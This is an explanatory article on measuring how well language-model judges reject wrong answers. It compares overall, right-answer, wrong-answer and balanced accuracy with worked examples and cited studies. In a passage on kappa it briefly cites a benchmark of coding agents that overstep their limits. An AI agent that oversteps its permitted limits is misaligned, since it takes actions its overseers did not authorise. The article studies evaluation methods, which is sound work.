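# How well language models detect wrong answers: accuracy on incorrect responses compared with overall judging accuracy

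## What is measured when a model judges a student's answers?

A language model acting as a judge receives a question and somebody's answer, and returns a verdict on whether the answer is right. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. In an early and influential test, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 which of two chatbot replies was better. GPT-4 agreed with human choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

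The student is whoever wrote the answer, which in most studies is another language model but can also be a schoolchild. Developers use models as judges because human marking is slow. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) estimates that labelling programming feedback from five models took 200 person-hours. Model judges score benchmarks, pick one answer out of many samples, supply rewards during training, or check what a tutoring system tells pupils. The judge needs checking too, and a single percentage is a poor way to do this because it combines two different mistakes, accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one.

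### One problem, two solutions, four outcomes

Zheng and colleagues include this problem in their appendix. Benjamin buys five copies of a sci-fi novel at 20 dollars each, three history books at 30 dollars each and two philosophy books at 45 dollars each. How much does he pay in total? Suppose one student correctly answers 100 + 90 + 90 = 280 dollars, and another incorrectly answers 295 dollars. A good judge marks 280 correct and 295 wrong, but a bad one might reject 280 or accept 295.

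GPT-4 wrongly accepted 295 when researchers showed it two student answers, 115 and 295 dollars, and asked which was better. It worked out the three subtotals correctly, but wrote that they add up to 295 and called that answer accurate. Given the same problem without the student answers, it got 280. The researchers attribute the mistake to the answers in the prompt, which they say misled GPT-4. Across ten maths questions, each run twice with the order of the two answers swapped, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 runs.

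Every verdict on a single answer lands in one of four cells:

| | Verdict: "correct" | Verdict: "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** (280 dollars) | A: right answer accepted | B: false rejection |
| **Answer is wrong** (295 dollars) | C: false acceptance | D: wrong answer rejected |

With A, B, C and D standing for the number of verdicts in each cell, the three accuracies are:

- overall accuracy = (A + D) / (A + B + C + D), the share of all verdicts that are right;
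- right-answer accuracy = A / (A + B), the share of right answers that the judge accepts;
- wrong-answer accuracy = D / (C + D), the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects.

Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the last two.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statute law, compares a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers with human verdicts. Out of every 100 answers, 72.0 were right, of which the judge accepted 61.2 and rejected 10.8. The other 28.0 were wrong, of which it accepted 0.9 and rejected 27.1. Its overall accuracy was therefore 88.3% (61.2 + 27.1), with 85% accuracy on right answers (61.2 out of 72.0) and nearly 97% on wrong answers (27.1 out of 28.0). The judge was strict and tended to fail answers that agreed with the facts but left something unspecified.

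Judges are often less accurate on wrong answers than on right ones, sometimes by a very wide margin, although the definitions don't require this. Most of the judges that Jain and colleagues tested, for example, accepted over 96% of valid feedback and rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback.

Statisticians call right-answer accuracy sensitivity and wrong-answer accuracy specificity, while machine-learning papers mostly call them true positive rate and true negative rate. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the first as the probability that the judge accepts a response whose final answer matches the key, and the second as the probability that it rejects a response whose final answer does not. Other papers report error rates instead. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026), a study of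 judges on questions about perovskite solar cells, reports a false acceptance rate (100% minus wrong-answer accuracy) and a false rejection rate (100% minus right-answer accuracy).

The term "student wrong accuracy" comes from *JudgeBoard* (Bi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), a November 2025 benchmark whose leaderboard lists it next to overall accuracy. *JudgeBoard* found that weak judges tended to agree with the student whatever the student had written. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), which appeared seven months later and shares an author with *JudgeBoard*, ranks 16 small judges by overall accuracy alone. The best scored 89.55%.

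Judges sometimes return output that the scoring program cannot read as a verdict, and this affects all three accuracies. In Jain and colleagues' data, about 9.7% of outputs were unreadable. Laddha and colleagues label such outputs "Undefined", which never matches the true verdict and so counts as an error. Zhou and colleagues score them as half an acceptance, which pulls both right-answer and wrong-answer accuracy towards 50%. The choice hardly matters for a judge that rarely produces unreadable output, but the smallest models produce a fair amount of it.

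### Where the gold label comes from

Filling in the four cells requires knowing which answers are right. Researchers use a gold label for this, which is the verdict they treat as true when they score the judge.

For questions with one short answer, a program can label the student's answer right or wrong. Laddha and colleagues extract the student's final answer and compare it with the dataset's key. The comparison is numerical for school arithmetic, symbolic for competition maths and by letter for multiple choice. In the solar-cell study, Han and colleagues computed the correct answers to 755 questions from measurements in 45,441 records of experimental devices. They set a tolerance for each type of question, such as 1% for looking up a single value, 5% for a median and an exact match for a count.

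When a question has many acceptable answers, people have to decide whether a response is correct. In *Beyond Consensus*, experts read each comment a model made on a student's faulty Python program and marked it valid or invalid. Human markers also need rules. Under the guidelines in *Judging the Judges* (2024), they are to grade like a teacher marking an exam. They are to fail "December" when the answer key has "December 20", pass "December 20, in Paris" if the extra detail is not false, and answer "maybe" when they lack the knowledge to decide.

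Gold labels contain mistakes. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes 26 answers that a dataset's labels marked incorrect although human annotators judged them factually correct. A judge that correctly accepts those answers is marked down on wrong-answer accuracy. Maths answer keys can produce the opposite error because they cover only the final answer. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cliff* that a program that checks final answers may pass a solution reached by a guess or flawed reasoning. If a careful judge rejects such a solution, this is counted as a false rejection.

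The standard scores also don't take the judge's reasons into account. A judge that rejects 295 because it thinks the total should be 300 gets the same credit as one that finds the faulty addition. *Cliff*, unusually, tests for this. Human experts marked the first mistake in each of 50 wrong maths solutions, and the paper measured how far from that point the judge placed it. When given a correct solution to work from, Qwen3-32B was off by 3.3 sentences on average.

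### With or without the answer key

Researchers always have a gold label, but the task changes a good deal depending on whether they give the judge the correct answer.

In reference-based judging, the prompt contains a known correct answer. Laddha and colleagues give the judge the question, the reference (a worked solution where the dataset has one, otherwise the final answer) and the student's reasoning, and ask for a verdict. In the bookshop problem, the prompt would include 280, so the judge could reject 295 without doing any arithmetic. Reference-free judging omits the correct answer, so the judge has to check the student's reasoning or solve the problem itself. JudgeBoard uses this method. Its prompt contains the question and the student's explained answer, and instructs the judge to end with either "correct" or "wrong".

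Han and colleagues tested the same judges with and without the answer key on 4,530 answers about solar cells. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 0.1% of the wrong answers when it had the key and 11.1% when it had only the question and the answer. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 17.0% and 58.0%. Passages from the scientific literature helped Claude much less than the key did. With up to eight passages in the prompt, it still accepted 8.9% of wrong answers. The questions asked for things like medians over many papers, which eight passages are not enough to determine. Accuracy on wrong answers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was in the prompt. The figure without a key is usually more relevant in practice, because in many applications the correct answer is not yet known.

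A judge can be unreliable even when it has a reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and found that verdicts became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the model had learned in training. Incomplete references cause a milder problem. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, judging against references produced 5 lenient errors and 66 strict ones across 624 answers, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers. The benefit of a reference also depends on the question having one answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found that a reference helped on single-answer questions. On news summaries, where many versions are acceptable, adding a model summary alongside the original article undid most of the benefit of providing the article.

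### A verdict on one answer, or a choice between two

GPT-4 made its error about the 295 dollars in what Zheng and colleagues call pairwise comparison, where the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. *No Free Labels* (2025) uses "single grading" for the alternative, where the judge sees one answer alone. Single grading can produce a score, such as 1 to 10, or a yes or no.

A choice between two answers shows which one the judge prefers, but not whether either is right. When the candidates were 115 and 295, both were wrong, so the judge could not have chosen a correct answer. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) lets the judge answer "no preference", since both candidates may be right or both wrong. It also asks every question twice, with the order of the candidates reversed the second time, because judges tend to favour an answer for its position in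 the prompt.

A model can judge noticeably better when it chooses between two answers than when it scores each one separately. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested GPT-5 both ways, with separate scores from 0 to 100. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score although one was better. When asked to choose between them directly, it picked one in 97.9% of those pairs, with 78.5% accuracy.

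Pairwise benchmarks can also break down average accuracy. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), for example, reports a judge's accuracy separately for eight conditions, including factual errors, answer length and answer order, because two judges with similar totals "may fail for very different reasons". But pairwise tests do not provide the yes/no verdict on each answer needed to calculate wrong-answer accuracy as defined above.

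### Two meanings of "false negative"

The terms "positive" and "negative" cause real confusion in this literature, because authors disagree about what the judge is looking for.

Zhou and colleagues treat a right answer as the positive case, so a false negative is a right answer that the judge rejects. *Beyond Case Law* follows the same convention. Kumar and colleagues treat the judge as an error detector and a defect as the positive case, so a false negative is a defect that the judge misses. The meaning of "specificity" changes too. For Kumar and colleagues, it is the share of error-free text that the judge does not flag, which corresponds to right-answer accuracy. Under the convention of Zhou and colleagues, it would be wrong-answer accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the same under both conventions because it averages right-answer and wrong-answer accuracy.

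The results in *Cliff* can be read in two ways, which give different accuracies on wrong answers. Han and colleagues gave judges 50 right and 50 wrong maths solutions, and with a correct reference Qwen3-32B made no false positives and nine false negatives. *Cliff* defines a false positive as the rejection of a correct solution, which would mean that the judge accepted nine of the 50 wrong solutions, for a wrong-answer accuracy of 82%, and made no mistakes on the right ones. But *Cliff* also suggests that some false negatives arise because the checking program passes solutions with flawed reasoning, which would explain a judge rejecting "right" answers, not accepting wrong ones. The false negatives also rise to 36 when the reference is deliberately incorrect, as would be expected if the judge were rejecting right answers for disagreeing with it. On this second reading, the judge caught every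 wrong solution and rejected nine right ones. The overall accuracy is 91% either way.

Readers can usually tell what a rate measures by checking its denominator. A rate calculated over wrong answers shows how often the judge misses errors, whatever it is called. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" are clear without this check because they describe what the judge did with the answer.

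## Why can high overall accuracy hide a judge that misses errors?

Overall accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, weighted by how many of each the test set contains. If 92.5% of the answers are right, a judge can do very badly on the 7.5% that are wrong and lose only a few percentage points of overall accuracy.

### The arithmetic

Write f for the wrong share, W for wrong-answer accuracy and R for right-answer accuracy. Out of every 100 answers, 100 × f are wrong, and the judge rejects a fraction W of them. The other 100 × (1 − f) are right, and it accepts a fraction R of those. There is no other way to give a correct verdict, so

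overall accuracy = f × W + (1 − f) × R

Subtracting W from both sides gives the gap between the headline figure and the accuracy on wrong answers:

overall accuracy − W = (1 − f) × (R − W)

The gap depends on the judge through R − W and on the test set through 1 − f, so the choice of test set partly determines its size. The gap can also be negative. For example, the strict judge in *Beyond Case Law* had an overall accuracy 8.5 points below its accuracy on wrong answers.

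Medical tests have the same problem. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* (Grunau and Linn, 2018) describes a study of 350 patients that compared an exercise test for heart disease with an angiogram. The exercise test caught 60% of the sick patients and cleared 91% of the healthy ones. About 65% of the patients were sick, so its overall accuracy was 71%. With the same two rates, overall accuracy would be 89% if 5% of patients were sick and 63% if 90% were. Grunau and Linn call the proportion of sick patients in such a study "artificial" because researchers set it according to budget, convenience and which patients are available.

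### Two judges and 1,000 answers

Take an invented test set of 1,000 answers, of which 75 are wrong. Judge A accepts 96% of the right answers and rejects 25% of the wrong ones. Judge B accepts 84% and rejects 54%. (These rates are close to what Jain and colleagues measured for a typical judge and for Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

Judge A accepts 888 of the 925 right answers and rejects an expected 18.75 of the 75 wrong ones, for an overall accuracy of 90.7%. Judge B accepts 777 right answers and rejects an expected 40.5 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 81.8%. Judge A's accuracy is almost nine points higher, but it accepts about 56 wrong answers, while judge B accepts only about 35.

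A program that labels every answer "correct" would score 92.5%, more than either judge. To beat this baseline, a judge has to reject more wrong answers than right ones. Judge A rejects about 19 wrong answers and 37 right ones, while Judge B rejects about 40 wrong answers and 148 right ones. A judge that accepts everything is also useless for scoring students because it gives every student a perfect score whatever their true accuracy, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out.

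A judge that scored 90.7% overall on this test set could have any wrong-answer accuracy from 0% to 100%. It would get that score if it caught every error and accepted 89.9% of right answers, or if it caught no errors and accepted 98.0% of right answers. Readers who also know R can solve the identity for W, but dividing by f (0.075 here) makes any rounding error in the overall score 13 times larger.

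If half of the answers were wrong and the judges' two rates stayed the same, overall accuracy would drop to 60.5% for judge A, 69.0% for judge B and 50% for the accept-everything baseline. Judge A's gap between overall and wrong-answer accuracy would shrink from 65.7 points to 35.5, even though the judge would still catch the same share of errors.

The two judges change places where judge A's 12-point advantage on right answers balances judge B's 29-point advantage on wrong ones:

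0.12 × (1 − f) = 0.29 × f, so f = 0.12 / 0.41 ≈ 29%

Judge A has the higher overall accuracy when fewer than 29% of the responses are wrong. At 29%, both judges score 75.2%, and above that, judge B has the higher overall accuracy.

Something very similar happens with real models. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested whether models can check the labels of a grammar benchmark. Each item is a pair of sentences with a label for which one is acceptable, so the label plays the part of the student's answer. Out of 348 English pairs, 19 had a label that most human raters did not support, which means that approving every label would be right about 94.5% of the time. Tang and Qu scored the models and single human raters against the majority of the remaining raters:

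| | Agreement with the human majority | Unsupported labels caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, choosing the better sentence | 95.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, rating each sentence separately | 90.1% | 39% |
| One human rater | 86.9% | 47% |

Ranking by agreement gives the opposite order from ranking by errors caught. The catch rates are rough because there were only 19 bad labels, but all three models tested showed the same pattern when choosing between sentences, with agreement of 94% to 95% and catch rates of 9% to 20%.

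### Other ways to summarise a judge in one number

According to *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, most papers still summarize a judge's performance with a single accuracy or agreement score. Researchers have proposed several replacements for overall accuracy. The table applies the main ones to judges A and B and to two judges that each give the same verdict every time.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Accepts everything | Rejects everything |
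|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-answer accuracy | 96% | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| Wrong-answer accuracy | 25% | 54% | 0% | 100% |
| Overall accuracy, 7.5% wrong | 90.7% | 81.8% | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Overall accuracy, 50% wrong | 60.5% | 69.0% | 50% | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy | 60.5% | 69.0% | 50% | 50% |
| Youden's J | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean | 39.7% | 65.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa, 7.5% wrong | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
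| Cohen's kappa, 50% wrong | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Scott's pi, 7.5% wrong | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.04 | −0.86 |
| Scott's pi, 50% wrong | 0.10 | 0.37 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

**Balanced accuracy and Youden's J.** Balanced accuracy, (R + W) / 2, is what overall accuracy would be if half of the answers were wrong. Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, is R + W − 1. The two rank judges in the same order because J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. Neither depends on the share of answers that are wrong. A judge that always gives the same verdict gets a J of 0.

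Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, mainly because of how it relates to comparisons between students. If one student is right 10 points more often than another, the measured difference will average 2.1 points with a judge whose J is 0.21 and 3.8 points with one whose J is 0.38. They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked the students best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for overall accuracy. The simulation drew the judges' rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so many of the judges were worse than chance, and the exact margin may not carry over to real judges.

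Balanced accuracy and J don't show whether a judge is more likely to accept wrong answers or reject right ones. A judge with judge A's two rates swapped, accepting 25% of right answers and rejecting 96% of wrong ones, also has a J of 0.21.

The **harmonic mean**, 2RW / (R + W), is low whenever either rate is low. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use it in *ProcessBench*, where a model must find the first wrong step in a maths solution or conclude that there isn't one. They chose it to penalise both models that are too critical and models that can't find errors. But swapping R and W also leaves the harmonic mean unchanged, so it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of model.

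*ProcessBench* calls this number "F1", which is confusing because F1 normally means the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Ordinary F1 depends on which verdict counts as positive. With "correct" as the positive verdict, judge A scores 95.0%, judge B 89.5% and the accept-everything judge 96.1%. With "wrong" as the positive verdict, they score 28.7%, 30.7% and 0%.

**Chance-corrected agreement.** Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi both have the form (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where observed agreement is the overall accuracy. Chance agreement is how often the judge would match the gold labels if it gave its verdicts at random, in some fixed proportion. Cohen uses the judge's own proportion of "correct" verdicts alongside the proportion of right answers, while Scott uses the average of the two for both. *Judging the Judges* recommends reporting Scott's pi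 next to percent agreement because it separates judges better. Llama-3 8B, for example, had over 80% agreement with humans but a pi of only 0.59. (One of its appendices explains the difference between pi and kappa correctly, but the formula for pi in the next appendix on metrics has Cohen's chance term in it.)

On the invented test set, kappa and pi both show that the judge that accepts everything is poor, but they still score judge A higher than judge B. Judge B gets the higher kappa once more than about 9% of the answers are wrong, and the higher pi once more than about 10% are. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, likewise found that the worse of two classifiers can get the higher kappa on unbalanced data.

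Kappa also tends to be low when one kind of answer is rare, even if agreement is high, so some papers treat low values as an artefact. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, reports kappas of −0.01 and −0.02 between Gemini 3 Flash and human annotators on two rare kinds of violation, and attributes them mostly to that rarity. Rarity can explain a small kappa but not a negative one. The numerator of Cohen's kappa is 2 × f × (1 − f) × J, so a low wrong share shrinks kappa towards zero without changing its sign. A negative kappa means that R + W is below 1 on that sample. With very few violations this may be due to chance, but the sample still contains no evidence that the judge can detect them.

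*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for the same reason and reports raw agreement alongside two substitutes for kappa, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. For yes/no verdicts, PABAK is twice the overall accuracy minus 1, so it has all the same problems as overall accuracy. AC1 does little better here, with scores of 0.89 for judge A, 0.76 for judge B and 0.92 for the judge that accepts everything.

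### How bad is a missed error?

On the test set with 75 wrong answers, judge B catches about 22 more errors than judge A but also rejects 111 more right answers, or roughly five extra false rejections for every extra error caught. Judge B is the better choice if a missed error does more than about five times as much harm as a false rejection, and judge A is better otherwise.

Overall accuracy and balanced accuracy both weight false acceptances against false rejections without regard to the actual consequences of either mistake. Overall accuracy treats the two as equally bad. On this test set, balanced accuracy treats one false acceptance as being as bad as 12.3 false rejections, because the set has 12.3 times as many right answers as wrong ones.

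In one example from Collot and colleagues, two judges screened 1,000 responses, of which 200 broke a rule. One judge found 50 of the violations and raised 20 false alarms, and the other found 40 with no false alarms. The first judge has the higher balanced accuracy, 61% to 60%, and Collot and colleagues say that this metric "correctly" identifies it as better. But whether catching ten more violations is worth 20 false alarms depends on what the violations are.

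Collot and colleagues prefer a single number because two numbers leave it unclear which judge is better when one has the higher R and the other the higher W. That ambiguity is real, but a single number hides how it was resolved. Given both rates and the share of wrong responses expected in use, readers can decide how much each kind of error matters. In their limitations section, Collot and colleagues also recommend looking at the error rates for each class.

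### A model of leniency

A judge's J doesn't indicate whether it leans towards accepting or rejecting. *Judging the Judges* separates ability from leaning with a model that has two parameters. The judge knows the right verdict with probability Pc. Otherwise it guesses, and says "correct" with probability P+ whether or not the answer is right. This gives

R = Pc + (1 − Pc) × P+

W = Pc + (1 − Pc) × (1 − P+)

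Adding the two lines cancels P+ and leaves R + W = 1 + Pc. So Pc = R + W − 1, which is Youden's J. To find P+, note that the judge accepts a wrong answer only when it doesn't know the verdict and guesses "correct". Hence 1 − W = (1 − Pc) × P+, and

P+ = (1 − W) / (1 − Pc) = (1 − W) / (2 − R − W)

Judge A has a Pc of 0.21 and a P+ of 0.95, so in this model it identifies the correct verdict about a fifth of the time and otherwise accepts nearly every answer. Judge B has a Pc of 0.38 and a P+ of 0.74. The judge with A's rates swapped has the same Pc as A, 0.21, but a P+ of 0.05.

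Appendix O of *Judging the Judges* derives the same formulas in different notation. It gives Pc = tP/s + tN/(1 − s) − 1, where s is the share of right answers. The text describes tP and tN as the true positive and true negative rates, but the equations define them as shares of all answers, so tP/s is R and tN/(1 − s) is W. Entering judge A's rates of 0.96 and 0.25 as tP and tN would give a Pc of 3.4, which is impossible for a probability.

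The appendix gives estimates of both parameters for 11 judges that had reference answers, and P+ is above 0.5 for ten of them. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B both have a Pc of 0.87, but P+ is 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.90 for Llama-3 70B. Under the statistical model, these values imply that GPT-4 Turbo rejects about 91% of wrong answers and Llama-3 70B about 88%.

The exception, JudgeLM-7B, has a reported P+ of 0.19, which would make it a harsh judge, but this doesn't fit the paper's other scores. With that P+ and a Pc of 0.68, it should pass about 54% of answers, but it passed 75% on average, more than the 70% that humans passed. A P+ of about 0.85 would match the 75%, so the published value is probably a mistake.

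To validate Pc, the paper reports its correlation of 0.98 with Scott's pi across the judges. That isn't strong evidence, because both numbers are calculated from the same verdicts. The two parameters can reproduce any R and W that add up to at least 1, so these rates can't show whether a judge really either knows or guesses.

Psychologists have used the same equations, which they call the two-high-threshold model, for decades to study recognition memory, where people say whether they have seen an item before. *Bayesian modeling of item heterogeneity in dichotomous recognition memory data* (Güsten, Berron and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this model with signal detection theory, which has no separate state of knowing. If signal detection theory applied to judges, every answer would look right to the judge to some degree, right answers would look better on average, and the judge would accept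 any answer that looked good enough. The usual measure of ability is d′, the difference between how right the average right answer and the average wrong answer look, in standard deviations.

The comparison of judges A and B depends a lot on the choice of model. In the leniency model, judge B can work out the verdict nearly twice as often as judge A. In the simplest version of signal detection theory, with two bell curves of equal width, d′ is 1.08 for judge A and 1.09 for judge B, so they are about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and judge B is just stricter. If judge A were strict enough to accept only 84% of right answers, its wrong-answer accuracy would rise to about 53%, almost the same as judge B's. A higher J can therefore come from a stricter threshold instead of better judgement, and one pair of rates per judge isn't enough to tell which.

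One could find out by making the same judge stricter or more lenient and measuring both rates each time. R + W stays constant if the judge only guesses differently, but usually changes if it moves a threshold. Prompts can shift how many answers a judge accepts. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge whose prompt contained mostly "yes" examples accepted 86.0% of answers on one dataset, 29.5 points more than the human consensus. With mostly "no" examples, it stayed within 1.5 points of the consensus. An estimate of P+ therefore applies to a judge together with its prompt.

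Pc isn't a fixed property of the judge either. Güsten and colleagues note that the two-high-threshold model assumes all items are equally difficult. In their simulations, its ability estimates correlated with true ability at 0.89 when the test matched the participants' level and at 0.80 when it was too hard.

### The judge that rejects everything

Wrong-answer accuracy is just as easy to game as overall accuracy, because a judge that rejects every answer scores 100% on it. It therefore needs to appear alongside right-answer accuracy.

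Rejecting too many valid solutions is also a practical problem. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task. Depending on the model that wrote them, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones.

Ranking the models by wrong-answer accuracy alone would be very misleading here. Programs written by Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro rejected 95.4% of invalid solutions, slightly more than the 94.6% for GPT-6 Astra. But they accepted only 27.4% of valid solutions, compared with 67.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Yin and colleagues rank models by the sum of the two rates minus 100, which is Youden's J in percentage points. GPT-6 Astra comes first on this measure with 62.1, and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scores 22.8.

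Even the two rates together can hide how errors are spread across tasks, because they are averages over many tasks. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, at least 88% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task, right or wrong. In one banking task, the program allowed only the operations on a list that omitted a permitted database query, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. A right-answer accuracy of 60% could mean that a model's programs reject four in ten valid solutions on every task, or that they work on most tasks and reject everything on the rest.

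## How is a test set of wrong answers built, and how does that change the result?

Wrong-answer accuracy depends on which wrong answers a test set contains, not on how many of its answers are wrong. The same judge can catch nearly every error in one set and far fewer in another. Part of that difference comes from the researchers' choices about questions, students, labels and sample size.

### Choosing the questions

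Most test sets reuse questions from public benchmarks, because these come with answer keys. Laddha and colleagues took 32,412 questions from eight benchmarks covering maths, school science and general reasoning. Zheng and colleagues built *ProcessBench* with maths problems from four sources, ranging from school word problems (GSM8K) to Olympiad problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH).

A judge may have seen the answers to public questions during training, and can then reject a wrong answer by recalling the correct one. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *Hard2Verify* by using 80 problems from competitions held in 2024 or later. The problem is also open-ended in 78.5% of their samples, so those samples have no short answer for a judge to remember. Using recent problems only helps for a while, because newer models train on newer data.

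### Where the wrong answers come from

The most direct way to get wrong answers is to have models attempt the questions, which produces natural mistakes like those a judge would meet in use. *ProcessBench* uses 12 open models from the Qwen and Llama families. *Hard2Verify* uses GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were among the strongest models of 2025.

The number of wrong answers then depends on how good the students are. Laddha and colleagues chose a strong student, Qwen2.5-32B, and a weaker one, LLaMA-3.1-8B. They reasoned that answers from a near-perfect student would mostly test whether a judge can confirm correct work, and would miss the harder task of finding subtle errors. On the 1,319 GSM8K problems, the strong student made only 60 mistakes and the weaker one made 231. Across all eight datasets, their accuracies imply that about 22% of the strong student's answers and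 42% of the weaker student's were wrong, or 32% overall. A judge that accepted every answer would therefore have scored about 68%, the baseline for the best judge's 89.55%.

**Planted errors.** Researchers can also take a right answer and put a mistake in it. For *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, GPT-4o wrote a flawed counterpart to each of 2,092 correct answers, using one of four kinds of error:

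- a plausible but unsupported claim;
- a reversed logical relationship, such as cause and effect;
- an overclaim, where a qualified statement becomes absolute;
- an omission of an essential condition, such as a medical contraindication.

There are 523 pairs of each kind. GPT-4o also rated each error from 1 to 5 for how hard it was to spot, and rewrote those rated below 4 up to three times.

Researchers who plant errors know what each error is and can include equal numbers of each kind. Their labels also don't depend on a program reading the student's answer correctly. But Pandit and colleagues chose not to plant errors because planted ones may not resemble the mistakes that models make on their own.

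The results can also depend heavily on which model writes the errors. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* replaced GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the writer for 200 of its questions, keeping the correct answers and instructions the same. The seven judges did 17.8 points worse on average on Claude's errors, and one did 40 points worse on factual errors. GPT-4o's subtlety ratings are a poor control for this difference in difficulty, because they were almost equal for the two sets, at 3.82 for its own errors and 3.88 for Claude's.

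The ranking of judges was much more consistent between the two sets, with rank correlations of 0.84 or higher for three of the four kinds of error, but only 0.25 for omissions. Planted errors are therefore reasonably good for comparing judges on one test set, but a judge that catches 90% of them may catch a very different share of natural errors.

**Errors that judges missed.** Most of the seven judges scored above 90% on most parts of the full set, which made them hard to tell apart. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* therefore defines two harder subsets. The first contains the 245 pairs (11.7%) that at least one judge got wrong.

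This selection is circular, because it keeps all of a judge's errors and drops most of the pairs it judged correctly. A judge with 60 errors, all of them in the subset, would have an accuracy of 97% on the full 2,092 pairs but 76% on the 245 selected pairs. Judges outside the original seven get an unfair advantage, because the subset leaves out pairs that only they would fail. The filter also used only the original order, in which the correct answer always came first, so it missed pairs that judges failed only when the order was reversed.

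The other subset has 139 pairs and doesn't use the judges' errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given 288 pairs to make harder by adding a minor flaw to the correct answer and one or two true statements to the wrong one, and it succeeded with 139. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also one of the seven judges, so this set isn't fully independent of them either, but Gemini came only third among the judges.

In the first subset (245 pairs), the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 at spotting omissions, scoring 70.5% against 59.2%. That advantage disappeared in the second subset (139 pairs), where Haiku scored 33.3% and Sonnet 36.7%. Circular selection may have created the original gap, but it could also be due to chance, because the subsets contain only 39 and 30 omissions and the two judges' confidence intervals overlap in both.

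Selecting by failure also changes the mix of errors. Unsupported claims make up a quarter of the full set but 62% of the 245 pairs. Weighting the judges' scores on the four kinds of error by each kind's share of the 245 pairs puts Sonnet 24 points ahead of Llama-3.3-70B. With equal weights, the lead is 14 points.

### Labelling the final answer or every step

A program can label tens of thousands of responses at almost no cost by comparing final answers with a key, but it has to find the final answer first. Laddha and colleagues' program failed to do so for 6.2% of LLaMA-3.1-8B's responses to MATH, a set of competition problems. According to one appendix, such responses count as incorrect, but according to another, they are excluded from judging. The reported total of 64,824 verdicts, one per question and student model, suggests that they were included. If so, 310 of LLaMA-3.1-8B's 2,527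 "wrong" MATH answers were labeled wrong only because the program couldn't find a final answer, and some may be right.

Expert labelling is much slower. In *ProcessBench*, three annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics looked for the first mistake in each solution, using a reference solution. If they disagreed, more annotators joined, up to five in total, until three agreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly because the annotators never agreed.

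Discarding disputed cases makes the labels more reliable but probably makes the test easier. Among the Omni-MATH solutions that were kept, the first three annotators had agreed on 80% of the correct ones and only 48% of the flawed ones. The discarded solutions therefore likely include many with errors that are hard to identify, which would probably be hard for a judge model too.

*Hard2Verify* took more than 500 hours to label 1,860 steps in 200 responses. It counts a step as wrong if it contains a mistake, relies on a result without proper justification or builds on an earlier mistake. A response counts as right only if every step is right. In *ProcessBench*, the task is to find only the first error, because whether later steps are wrong is debatable. If a student finds x = 2 when x is really 3, the algebra that follows can be valid but still not lead to the right answer.

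### Right answers reached by bad reasoning

The two ways of labelling give different labels to solutions that reach the right answer through a mistake. On multiple-choice questions, a flawed solution can reach the right answer by luck. WinoGrande questions, for example, have two options, so guessing gets about half of them right. LLaMA-3.1-8B got 61.4% right.

It also happens in maths, and more often on harder problems. *ProcessBench* started with equal numbers of right and wrong final answers, and its experts then found mistakes in many solutions with right answers. Their counts show how much the choice of label would affect two hypothetical judges that never make a mistake by their own standard:

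| Source of problems | Right final answers with flawed reasoning | Wrong-answer accuracy of a perfect final-answer checker, using expert labels | Right-answer accuracy of a perfect step checker, using final-answer labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 96.6% | 96.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% | 84.2% | 81.2% |
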